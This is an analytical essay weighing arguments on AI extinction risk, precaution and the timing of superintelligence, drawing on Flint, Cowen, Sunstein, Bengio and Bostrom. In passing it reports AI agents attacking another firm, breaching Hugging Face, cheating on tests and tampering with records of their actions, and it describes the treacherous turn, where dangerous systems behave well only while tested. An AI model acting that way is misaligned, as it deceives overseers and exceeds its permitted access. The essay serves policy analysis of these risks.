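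Flint begins by observing that every powerful system in the world today relies on people to operate. A court can't serve a summons if all its staff stay at home, and even Google's search engine would eventually stop without the people who maintain its computers and power supply. AI may soon make it possible to build powerful systems that operate without people. He thinks this alone is a reason to pay attention.

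Flint is concerned because engineers are good at improving things they can tinker with. They have never been able to tinker with human minds, which has limited how fast courts, armies and companies could improve. Without that limit, people who control the new systems would probably gain power within years or decades, even if they later lost it to the machines. Past increases in human power have raised existential risk. People couldn't have destroyed civilisation five thousand years ago, but now they have nuclear weapons. He concludes that another rapid increase in power would probably raise the risk again.

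He then asks whether humanity already has the problem under control. He notes that companies release AI about as fast as ordinary economic incentives would predict. If countries had built nuclear weapons at whatever rate the market favoured, nobody would assume that rate was the wisest. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are an exception, because the company had a commercial reason to continue the training it held back. But it paused alone, and only after its agents had attacked another firm.

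Flint's argument works best as a reply to people who think they can dismiss the risk by refuting Bostrom. It doesn't depend on the orthogonality thesis or the treacherous turn, so objections to those don't affect it. Its weakness is that it generalises from a single history. Greater power has also helped people survive, through vaccines and better harvests, and Flint accepts that some increases in power lower existential risk. He shows that there is reason to worry, but a government choosing between spending $1 billion and $100 billion needs to know roughly how much to worry.

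In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, the philosopher Richard Chappell argues that nobody can reasonably put the chance of superintelligence arriving within ten years below 1%, and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive its arrival. He concludes that the risk warrants urgent research and precautions.

Chappell's 1% is the chance that the technology arrives, so it has to be multiplied by the chance that the technology then causes a catastrophe to give the p in the test. If the second chance is 10%, the risk is 0.1%. That would still justify a cheap and effective programme, but not an expensive one. AI has advanced so quickly that 1% now looks like a very low estimate for the arrival of superintelligence within a decade, so the argument is stronger than his minimal version.

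### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, draws nearly the opposite lesson from uncertainty. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he argues that nobody can predict the long-term effects of a radically new technology. Nobody who saw the first printing presses predicted that they would make possible the scientific revolution, as well as religious wars and totalitarian books. Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely.

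He also distrusts the way people come to believe in catastrophe. It is easier to describe destruction than to imagine in detail how a complicated society would adapt and prosper. So the longer someone reasons about an unknown future, the more pessimistic she will become, whether or not she has learned anything about it.

Scott Alexander answered him in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. Alexander describes the fallacy as concluding that "it'll be fine" because we have no idea what will happen. As a counterexample, he imagines that astronomers have spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody could predict what it would do, but that would not be a reason to relax.

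Alexander tries three ways of making Cowen's argument work and objects to each. The first is that the risk is low because new inventions have never wiped out humanity. This treats AI as one more invention instead of a more intelligent species, and Cowen gives no reason to prefer that comparison. The second is that extinction is only one of a hundred possibilities, and so has a 1% chance. But the possibilities needn't be equally likely, and anyone could lower the figure by inventing more of them. The third is that we should assume a probability of zero until somebody proves otherwise. Alexander replies that some doctors reasoned this way about Covid in its early days, when they took the lack of studies showing that it spread between people as a reason to think it didn't.

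The second of these replies is the strongest objection to what Cowen wrote. A driver with failing brakes is extremely unlikely to have any particular accident, such as hitting a blue van at a certain junction, but she is likely to have some accident. Many different scenarios could likewise lead to human extinction. Cowen can be right that each of them is improbable and still be wrong about their combined probability.

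Alexander overreaches, however, when he says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Such a person would have to give 50% to AI killing everyone, 50% to its curing ageing and 50% to its changing very little. At most one of these will happen, so the probabilities can't add up to 150%. Complete ignorance doesn't support a high estimate any more than a low one. (Alexander's own estimate of 33% rests on other arguments.)

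Cowen also has a better argument than the one Alexander attacks. To the question of whether anyone would board a plane without knowing if it could land, he answers that staying on the ground isn't an option, because war, great-power rivalry and new technology are ending the calm of recent decades anyway. He adds that AI might help with other existential risks, and that China might develop it first if America slowed down. He concludes that every available path is uncertain and that the one with more intelligence offers more in return, rather than simply that things will be fine.

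That is a serious argument against halting AI, but not against spending money to make it safer. Cowen himself supports alignment work and has funded some of it through Emergent Ventures, his grant programme. In an interview quoted in The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, he says he has never been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world. Someone can share that view and still put the chance at 1%. To reject cheap and effective precautions because the risk is too small, Cowen would have to be confident that it is below about 0.1%, and a radical agnostic can't be confident of that.

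### Whether anyone knows what works

The third premise, that some measures would lower the probability, is the hardest to establish. Shulman and Thornley can list many ways to reduce the risk from pandemics, including better protective equipment, safer laboratories and prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause one. These measures address dangers that scientists understand fairly well, but nobody understands superintelligence that well, because it doesn't exist.

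Developers know how to reduce some kinds of misconduct in today's systems, as OpenAI's tests after the July breach showed. But a measure that cuts today's incidents by 99% might cut the risk of extinction by much less, because the danger comes mainly from future systems that could recognise and defeat such measures. The e in the test refers to extinction, and nobody can measure it directly.

The research is also hard to check. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. With a sample that small, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as about 28%, and Navaie judged every paper himself. Nine of the ten discussed their own limitations. Researchers seem to be honest about their doubts but rarely have anyone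 else confirm their results, so a funder has little way of knowing which methods work.

Some measures could make things worse. OpenAI suspects that its training against malicious instructions did. A method that makes AI systems easier to control also makes them easier to sell, which could make more dangerous ones arrive sooner.

One commenter on Chappell's essay goes further and argues that AI safety is neither neglected nor tractable, since companies, universities and some governments already work on it, and nobody can study the safety of a technology that hasn't been invented. The first point matters only if existing work has used up the good opportunities, and the warnings that OpenAI missed before the breach of Hugging Face suggest that it hasn't. The second would be convincing if future systems had nothing in common with current ones, but agents already cheat on tests and tamper with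 records of their actions, and researchers can study why.

Flint replies to this kind of pessimism that "nothing can be done" is a very strong claim. Proving it would require ruling out every possible course of action. Physicists can perhaps do that for preventing the heat death of the universe, but nobody understands the development of AI well enough to do the same. Flint is right, but his argument doesn't establish the third and fourth premises. There may be an effective measure that nobody has identified, or that isn't worth taking.

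A better reply is that people can pay for research into how to reduce the risk. Suppose spending 0.1% of GDP a year for twenty years gave researchers a 1 in 10 chance of discovering how to remove a fifth of the risk. On average, it would remove 2% of the risk. If the risk is 1%, that is worth 0.01 × 0.02 × $10 million, or $2,000 per person, slightly more than the $1,700 cost. The government would still have to pay for whatever measure the researchers discovered, but it could also give up after, say, five unsuccessful years, having spent only $425 per person.

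The third premise is therefore more plausible for research and monitoring than for any finished solution. It requires only a reasonable chance that money and effort will improve on what people can do now, even if nobody today knows how to align a superintelligence. That chance is plausible in such a young field, though nobody can yet estimate it reliably.

### Why spending is easier to justify than a ban

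A ban on developing general AI might remove much more of the risk than research would, but it would cost far more. Suppose a twenty-year ban removed 80% of a 1% risk, which by the same test would be worth $80,000 per person. Suppose also that AI would otherwise have lowered the average person's chance of dying from disease during those years by one percentage point. At the same price per life, losing that benefit would cost $100,000 per person, even before counting any lost income, so the ban would fail the test.

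If the risk were 10%, the ban would be worth $800,000 per person and would easily be justified. It breaks even at a risk of 1.25%, about fifteen times the break-even point for the spending programme that removes a fifth of the risk. These inputs are invented, and a larger medical benefit would raise the ban's break-even point. The example shows why someone can consistently support safety research at a probability too low to justify a ban.

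According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the legal scholar John McGinnis sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk at present, not just against banning it, because regulation would slow progress that brings extraordinary benefits. This objection is strong against rules that slow all progress, but it weakens as measures slow progress less. It applies only partly to many measures, such as human review of AI-written code, and hardly at all to paying for more alignment researchers.

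Another legal scholar, Cass Sunstein, argues that regulators facing a possible catastrophe should choose the least costly way of achieving their aim, and turn to a ban only if cheaper measures could not reduce the risk enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not base their proposal for a worldwide halt on a small probability of catastrophe. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they distinguish their case from the view that people should ban superintelligence "just to be on the safe side". They worry that people who don't understand the danger will choose policies that fail to address it. Showing that a 1% risk justifies more spending does little to support their proposal, and doubts about a halt are not a reason to oppose that spending.

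The argument for spending on safety can also support a ban, though. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) consider a planner who wants the best for humanity and must weigh faster economic growth against the chance that AI takes over. They find that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large investments in safety. But if no amount of spending could eliminate the risk of extinction, the planner might prefer not to develop the technology at all.

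They reason that extra wealth is worth less to people who are already rich, so even enormous growth can't make up for a modest chance of losing everything. The result depends on that assumption, and Jones has found that people should accept much larger risks if AI would also sharply reduce death rates. Still, the result gives defenders of research a reason for caution. They oppose a ban on the assumption that less drastic measures will work, but if those measures kept failing as AI grew more powerful, a halt could become the least drastic way left to reduce the risk.

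## Precaution when no probability can be trusted

A government can often judge a precaution without an exact probability, but not always. The twenty-year ban in the earlier example broke even at a risk of 1.25%, and informed people's estimates fall on both sides of that figure. To decide on such a ban, a government needs either a better estimate or a rule that doesn't require one.

In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the odds, from deep uncertainty, where they can't. John Maynard Keynes gave the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years' time as examples of uncertainty, and wrote of such matters that "we simply do not know". He thought people cope by assuming that the future will resemble the past, by trusting current prices, or by copying the majority, and he expected all these habits to fail when they were most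 needed. They are common in the debate about AI. People rely on the past when they expect AI to be safe because earlier inventions were, and they copy the majority when they adopt the median answer from a survey.

Sunstein (2024), in *‘We simply do not know’*, doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. Some economists, including Milton Friedman, denied that such uncertainty exists, arguing that people's choices reveal the probabilities they have in mind. Sunstein replies that his Labradors also make choices about cars and strange noises. An observer could work out probabilities from those choices, but that wouldn't make them a good guide to action.

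He accepts that total ignorance is rare. Regulators can often say, for example, that a risk is between 1% and 5%, even if they can't be more precise. The decision is hard only when the break-even point lies inside that range.

### Weak and strong precaution

Many governments and treaties respond to uncertainty with a precautionary principle, often summarised as "better safe than sorry". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives two well-known versions. Under the weak one, in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. About 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists wrote a stronger one at the 1998 Wingspread conference. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and requires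 the activity's proponents to prove their case.

Applied to AI, the weak principle would stop a government from rejecting safety audits merely because nobody has proved that superintelligence would be dangerous. The strong principle would require a company to show that a system was safe before building it. Hardly anyone objects to the weak principle, but it gives little guidance, because it covers only "cost-effective" measures and it is hard to tell whether a measure is cost-effective without some idea of how likely the damage is.

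### Three rules for one decision

Decision theorists have proposed more exact rules. Suppose humanity must either proceed with building general AI or hold back forever, without knowing whether the AI would be safe. Suppose also that extinction has a value of 0, a future in which general AI works well has a value of 100, and a future without it has a value of 80.

| | AI would be safe | AI would be dangerous | Worst outcome | Greatest regret |
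|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Hold back | 80 | 80 | 80 | 20 |

The expected value of an option is the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the chance of danger is 10%, proceeding is worth 90, which is better than holding back, but if the chance is 30%, proceeding is worth 70, which is worse. The break-even point is 20%, so someone who can't say whether the risk is above or below that can't use expected value to choose between the two.

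Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of proceeding is worth 0 and the worst outcome of holding back is worth 80, so anyone who follows maximin holds back. They would do the same even if the chance of danger were one in a billion, or if a future without AI were worth 1 instead of 80.

The minimax regret rule takes account of missed opportunities by choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the difference between what people get and the best they could have got in the same circumstances. If they proceed and the AI is dangerous, they get 0 when they could have had 80, a regret of 80. If they hold back and the AI would have been safe, they get 80 when they could have had 100, a regret of 20. The rule therefore favours holding back.

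The answer changes if a future without AI is worth only 40, as it might be to someone who expects AI to end ageing and poverty. The greatest regret is then 40 from proceeding and 60 from holding back, so minimax regret favours proceeding. Maximin still favours holding back. Expected value favours proceeding if the risk is below 60%.

In a table with two options and two possible states of the world, minimax regret always gives the same answer as expected value with a 50% probability for each state, even though it doesn't use probabilities explicitly. Sunstein rejects treating outcomes with unknown odds as equally likely, because people who don't know the odds have no more reason to call them equal than to call them anything else. Anyone who accepts this objection has reason to be uneasy about using minimax regret here too.

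Theorists also disagree about which rule captures precaution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying and nobody knows why. Adding a chemical might save it, be unnecessary or do nothing, and would certainly harm animals that drink the water. Maximin implies leaving the lake alone, because adding the chemical could lead to the worst outcome, a dead lake and harmed animals. Minimax regret implies adding the chemical, because people might otherwise lose a lake they could have saved. Hansson thinks maximin gives the cautious answer, but Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to benefits people would forgo.

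### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

Nobody should use maximin for every decision, because it requires choosing a guaranteed 6 over an option that pays either 5 or 15. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, defended maximin for a limited set of cases. In an example that Sunstein quotes, one option leads either to $100 or to being shot, and the other leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. Most people with no idea of the odds would sensibly choose the second option, since an extra $50 isn't worth the danger of being shot.

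Gardiner thinks maximin is reasonable when:

- nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- the people choosing care little about anything they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes.

He adds that the threat must be realistic. According to Hopster, everyone who works on the precautionary principle seems to agree on that. Without this requirement, people would have to guard against every disaster anyone could imagine.

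Extinction would be unacceptable, and the spread of expert estimates suggests that nobody has a reliable probability for it. Companies are trying to build general AI and have already lost control of weaker systems for days at a time, which is evidence that the threat is realistic, though Kaplan would say it isn't.

Optimists deny that people would gain little from proceeding. A cure for cancer or another fifty years of healthy life is worth far more than an extra $50. Gardiner thought climate policy met this condition because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein doubts that even climate policy meets it, and says that eliminating the worst outcomes of AI would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. If the optimists are even roughly right about the benefits, Gardiner's version of maximin doesn't justify a permanent ban on general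 AI.

A defender of maximin could answer that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can justify risking them. The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets Gardiner's condition this way, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But people accept a small risk of death for an ordinary gain whenever they drive to a restaurant. Extinction may be different in kind from a single death, but a defender of maximin would still have to show that no benefit could justify even a very small risk of it.

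The condition is much easier to meet for measures that require giving up less. If a company tests a system for another month before release, its customers lose very little. Sunstein points out that maximin then risks becoming trivial, because everyone already agrees to pay $1 to remove a possible catastrophe. Maximin also works poorly for a society that faces many dangers at once. A society that applied it to a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability could spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for a serious danger with a 90% probability.

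He therefore suggests asking how much worse one option's worst outcome is than the other's, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Regulators can often answer both questions roughly without knowing the odds. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, goes further and argues that no single rule or formula can capture what precaution means.

### Risks on both sides

Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, raises a more basic objection to the strong precautionary principle: it forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. On the worst estimate, the existing limit would lead to more than 100 deaths a year. A stricter limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. Some researchers think that expensive regulation also kills people by making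 them poorer, and on a high estimate $200 million of costs would lead to about 30 deaths. A regulator who had to avoid any plausible risk of death could choose neither limit.

Long drug trials raise the same difficulty, because they protect patients from harmful drugs but delay useful ones. Building general AI risks extinction, but refusing to build it means people keep dying of diseases it might have cured. Mandel makes a point similar to Tegmark's, that too much caution could deprive humanity of a technology it needs to survive some other threat.

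A supporter of the strong principle might say that only people who want to change something have to prove that the change is safe. That would settle what to do, but only by treating the present as safe. Sunstein thinks the principle seems workable because people mind losses more than missed gains and tend to believe that nature is benign, but neither tendency shows that inaction is safer than action.

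Sunstein's objection works against a principle that counts any plausible harm, but not against one that compares harms. Extinction and a late cure are both bad, but may not be equally bad. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) defends a narrower rule of this kind, which recommends precautions against the worst outcomes when they would be catastrophic. His reasons are that people sometimes underrate such losses, that politicians put off measures that cost money now but bring benefits much later, and that risk differs from uncertainty.

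In his 2024 essay, Sunstein favors precaution. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and AI is one of his examples. But he also tells regulators to consider the best outcomes, "which may promise miracles", and accepts that no simple rule can settle the hardest cases.

Reducing Suffering's *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* (2005) reaches a similar position without any special principle. It criticises "better safe than sorry" and favours weighing good and bad outcomes in the same way, but still concludes that new and transformative technologies justify a high degree of caution.

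### The value of keeping a choice open

The table above includes only two choices, building general AI now or never building it, but people could also wait and decide later. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) argues that regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay to keep the ability to prevent it later. Economists call the benefit of keeping that ability "option value".

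Suppose the chance of danger is 10%, so that proceeding now is worth 90, and that waiting loses 1 point but allows research that will reveal for certain whether the AI is dangerous. People then build it in the 90% of cases where it is safe, getting 100, and hold back in the other 10%, getting 80. The average is 98, or 97 after subtracting the point lost by waiting, which is better than proceeding now.

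If the research would detect only half of the dangerous systems, waiting is worth 93. If it would detect none, waiting is worth 89, which is less than proceeding at once. The gain comes entirely from what people learn, and it disappears if waiting loses too much value. In this example, even perfect information is worth at most 8 points.

If dangerous systems behave perfectly during tests, as in the treacherous turn, researchers might test systems for years and learn nothing about which ones to trust. They might learn more by studying how training produces a system's aims, but they need AI systems to do that. A pause on releasing more powerful systems could allow that work, whereas a ban on all AI research would prevent much of it.

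A company that pauses alone can still decide next year whether to release its own system, but it can't undo a rival's launch. Most of the option value of waiting therefore depends on the leading companies or countries waiting together.

Delaying AGI can also do irreversible harm. Governments could lift a pause after a year, but anyone who died during that year would still be dead. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, notes that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. He distinguishes the value of keeping options open from the particular harm of losing something unique. An AI catastrophe would end humanity's ability to correct its mistakes and destroy something unique. A delay would leave most later choices open to the people who survived it.

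### Bengio's argument

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, argues for precaution in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He writes that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence behave morally, or even as its developers intend. People have given him many reasons not to worry, but none has given him a method for reliably controlling even today's most advanced systems. With so much at stake, he thinks people should have very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about.

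Nobody knows when general AI will arrive either, and laws and treaties can take years or decades to put in place. He concludes that governments should start work on them before they are sure they need them.

Bengio distinguishes the problem of controlling AI from the problem of coordinating people. If humanity could coordinate perfectly, it could avoid every experiment with a non-trivial chance of producing an uncontrolled system, and wouldn't strictly need to know how to control one. But companies and countries compete, so he wants a huge research effort on control as well as regulation and international agreements.

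He agrees that AI could bring immense benefits if people solved both problems. But he would accept finding a cure for cancer "a bit later" in return for more safety. In his view, even doubling life expectancy wouldn't be worth much if it came with a risk of everyone dying or losing their freedom.

Bengio is right to ask for positive evidence of safety, as drug regulators do. He goes too far when he writes that scientific decision theory leads to the precautionary principle. In the table above, expected value favours proceeding at a 10% risk, and many people would accept a 0.1% risk of death to double their life expectancy. Whether the trade is worth making depends on the size of the risk and the length of the delay, and he doesn't estimate either. His proposals for research and early preparation depend less on those numbers, because they would delay the benefits very little.

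Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that even a well-aligned AI would call for caution, because general intelligence may itself be dangerous to a species. Horseshoe crabs have survived for more than 450 million years without it, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and already threatens its own survival. But horseshoe crabs are a group of related species, and such groups usually last much longer than any single member. One intelligent species is also too small a sample to show that intelligence shortens survival, so his argument adds little to Bengio's.

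### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Critics often compare arguments like Bengio's to Pascal's wager. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists, because an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss, however small the chance that God exists. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, the same reasoning would justify any sacrifice to prevent it, even if the danger were almost certainly imaginary.

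Even finite stakes can cause problems. In a 2007 blog post on what he called Pascal's mugging, Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people unless he is given five dollars. In Bostrom's 2009 version, a short dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward.

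Suppose you think there is one chance in a trillion that the stranger is telling the truth, and he threatens to kill a thousand trillion people. The expected loss from refusing is a thousand lives, so by that measure you should pay. If you reply that the chance is one in a thousand trillion, he can threaten a thousand times as many people, and he can keep raising the number however low you set the probability.

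Philosophers call it fanaticism when tiny probabilities of vast stakes dominate every choice. A fanatical health minister would give up saving a million people for certain in exchange for a one in a trillion chance of saving ten million trillion. The expected number of lives saved is ten times as large, but she would almost certainly save nobody.

This result is hard to avoid without accepting something else that seems wrong. If you ignored every probability below one in a million, you would ignore 100,000 separate dangers that each had a one in two million chance of killing you, even though together they would give you about a 5% chance of dying. If you instead limited how bad any outcome can be, then past a certain point it would hardly matter whether another trillion people died. Maximin doesn't avoid the result either, because it ignores how unlikely a threat is, so Gardiner has to require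 that threats be realistic.

Bengio answers that the estimates are too large for the charge to apply. The median AI researcher in the survey he cites put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%, which he says is "not Pascal's wager territory". He adds that the loss doesn't have to be infinite to be unacceptable. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is several times the yearly chance of a fire in the earlier insurance example, and buying house insurance isn't usually considered a case of Pascal's mugging.

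The reply can use these figures even though no probability can be trusted, because it requires only good reason to think that the risk isn't astronomically small. People can have that without knowing whether the risk is 1% or 20%. They have no such reason in the mugger's case, because he has given no evidence of his powers and is about as likely to kill people because you paid as because you refused. The case for AI risk, by contrast, includes known ways for training to go wrong and real incidents in which systems acted against their makers' wishes.

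The reply is incomplete, though, because even if the risk is 5%, any one person or measure may change it only by a tiny amount. If the earlier programme of $30 billion a year for twenty years would remove a fifth of a 1% risk, a donor who contributes $1,000 to it reduces the chance of extinction by about one in 300 billion. That looks very much like the probabilities in Pascal's mugging.

However, the donor's effect is small because she funds a small share of a large project. If everyone pays, the programme lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points, which is an ordinary amount. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, her $1,000 would save about 0.027 lives in expectation, or about $37,500 per life. Similarly, one vote has a tiny chance of deciding a national election, but voting can still be worth the trouble because the result affects millions of people.

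The comparison with Pascal's mugging is fairer when the whole project would probably achieve nothing. Suppose a research programme could help only if a long chain of guesses about superintelligence were correct, and that even when fully funded it had a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction. Only an enormous estimate of the stakes could make it look worthwhile. At such low odds, its supporters also couldn't be confident that it was more likely to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one.

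Governments have less reason than individual donors to worry about this objection, since they can fund a whole programme or require every company to follow a rule. A measure that removed only a thousandth of a 1% risk would lower the chance of extinction by one in 100,000. That reduction is small but not absurdly so, and it would save 80,000 lives in expectation, given 8 billion people alive.

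## What delay costs and when accepting the risk is rational

If we postpone general AI, people will keep dying of diseases it might have cured. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks how much risk people should accept to avoid those deaths. His answer is the strongest reply to the case for precaution because it doesn't depend on denying the danger.

### Surgery and Russian roulette

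Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease. He thinks this fits better than the comparison critics sometimes make to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for little or nothing. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live for several more months. Her risk of dying is small on any one day but adds up over time. The operation might kill her at once, but if it succeeds she will have many more years in better health. Her decision depends on how dangerous the operation is, how much she would gain, and whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available.

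In this comparison, the disease stands for ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would mean 62 million more deaths. A one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of extinction would save an expected 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive. On this crude count, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

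Counting deaths treats the death of a child and the death of a 95-year-old as equal losses. Bostrom counts years of life instead.

### Launching now or never

In his simplest model, humanity must either launch a superintelligence today or never build one. He assumes that the average person alive today has about 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the same annual risk of death as a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would still die of accidents and some illnesses, but because their risk would not rise with age, they would live for roughly another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

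Let x be the probability that launching kills everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would rise to 67%.

The 97% figure is easy to misread. Launching with a 90% risk of killing everyone today would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 140. Many people would refuse that gamble, and Bostrom doesn't claim they should accept it. The model also leaves out the option most advocates of precaution prefer, launching later, when it is safer.

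### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model includes that option. If safety research reduces the risk by a tenth of its current level each year, a 50% risk falls to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. But some people die during the wait. Bostrom assumes that everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which corresponds to an average of 40 years left to live.

The table follows 1,000 people alive today and shows how many can expect to reach the long life that success would bring.

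| Risk today | If the launch is today | If the launch is in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 536 |
| 20% | 800 | 800 |
| 10% | 900 | 887 |

In the first row, 975 people survive the year and then have a 55% chance of a successful launch, which gives 536. Waiting is clearly worth it in this case. At a 20% risk, waiting makes almost no difference, and at 10%, the deaths during the year outweigh the improvement in safety.

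The general rule is that waiting another year is worthwhile as long as

d ÷ (1 − p) > m

where p is the risk today, d is how much it would fall in a year, and m is the mortality hazard. The left side is the proportional increase in the chance of success, and the right side is the proportion of people who die before they can benefit. At a 50% risk, the left side is 5 ÷ 50, or 10%, which is four times the mortality hazard. At a 20% risk it is 2 ÷ 80, or exactly 2.5%, so waiting stops being worthwhile.

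The formula in Bostrom's appendix puts the stopping point slightly lower, at 18.6%, because it treats time as continuous and counts the ordinary years people live while they wait. A risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall that far, and one that starts at 20% takes about eight months. Bostrom's table gives the same figures. (One entry in it seems to be a slip. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the table gives a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives about 31.)

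Someone alive today has a 50% chance of reaching the long life if the launch is immediate. If the launch comes after 9.4 years, she has a 79% chance of surviving until then and the launch has an 81% chance of succeeding, so her overall chance is 64%. If it comes after 30 years, the risk of extinction is about 2%, by far the lowest of the three, but her chance of reaching the long life is also the lowest, at 46%, because she will probably have died before the launch.

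The best delay also depends on how fast safety research progresses. If research halves a 50% risk of extinction every year, a wait of about four years is enough. If it reduces the risk by only 1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately, despite the 50% risk, because waiting would make so little difference. But nobody knows how fast safety research will reduce the risk. A government that wrongly thought progress was hopeless could launch at a 50% risk when a few years of work would have made the technology much safer.

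### Deaths in the next ten years

The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. An annual mortality hazard of 2.5% means 200 million deaths a year in a population of 8 billion, more than three times the 62 million implied by Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day. The actual death rate is about 0.8%. It can be that low even though the average person has only 40 years left, because most people die in old age. Bostrom gives everyone the same hazard every year, so many of those deaths occur too early in his model.

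In the model, about 21% of the people now alive die during the 9.4-year wait, but only about 7% would at the current death rate of 0.8% a year. If we use the current rate in the rule above, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to about 7%, instead of 20%, and a 50% risk justifies a wait of about 18 years. The best delay at that risk is between 9 and 18 years, because the death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged.

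The correction also changes the advice for less extreme risk estimates. At the 10% risk given by the median AI researcher, launching as soon as possible is best under Bostrom's simplest model. With today's death rate, the best choice under the same rule is to wait about three years. His broader point holds, because a delay of several decades would still be bad for most people now alive, but the case for haste is weaker than it appears from his tables.

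### Discounting and the value of extra years

Bostrom then drops the assumption that a year of life in the 30th century is worth as much as next year. If people discount future years by 3% annually, 1,400 years of life expectancy are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years are worth about 18. The long life is then less than twice as valuable as the short one, instead of 35 times. In the choice between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 44%.

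Two other changes concern how much people value the life they would gain. If life after a successful launch were twice as good as life now, people would have more reason to hurry. But a tenth extra century may matter less than a second, which is a reason for caution. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately.

The table shows how these changes affect the best delay when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

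| Assumptions | Best delay |
|---|---|
| Every future year counts equally | 9.4 years |
| People discount future years by 3% annually | 11.3 years |
| The same, and life after success is twice as good | 6.7 years |
| The same, and each extra year is worth less than the last | 8.4 years |

When safety research progresses at 10% a year, the answers stay fairly close together, and Bostrom is right to conclude that such adjustments don't overturn the basic result. But if it progresses at only 1% a year, discounting alone raises the best delay for a 50% risk from zero to 29 years. At 0.1% a year, the best delay is 142 years, which is practically a ban for people alive today.

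A better future justifies only limited extra risk, because people would also lose more if the launch failed. Even if life after success were infinitely good, waiting would be best at any risk above about 34%, assuming 10% annual progress and the 3% discount rate.

The figures for diminishing value come from research in health economics, and they imply only a mild aversion to risk. Under Bostrom's middle estimate, doubling a lifespan makes it about 67% more valuable. A person with 40 years left would refuse the coin toss he describes, but would accept one between immediate death and a little over 100 years of life. Many people would surely refuse that too. The estimates also come from questions about ordinary lifespans, so they are an unreliable guide to how much anyone would value 1,400 years.

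### A pause once the system exists

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Before general AI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it exists, they can examine it, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects this to bring a burst of progress, which he calls a "safety windfall", followed by diminishing returns.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, general AI is five years away and safety research reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. Once the system is ready, the rate jumps to 70% a year for about four months and 25% for the next year, then falls back to 5% and eventually 2%. A risk of 50% today would be 39% when the system was ready, 27% four months later, and 20% after another year. Bostrom finds it best to launch at that point. The 16-month pause would have nearly halved the risk, but further delay would reduce it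 much more slowly.

Bostrom finds that if people could also choose how quickly to reach general AI, they should often speed up so that the period of rapid safety research starts sooner. He sums up the approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the same scenario, the best plan is to skip the five years of preparation, pause for 16 months and launch 3.7 years earlier than planned.

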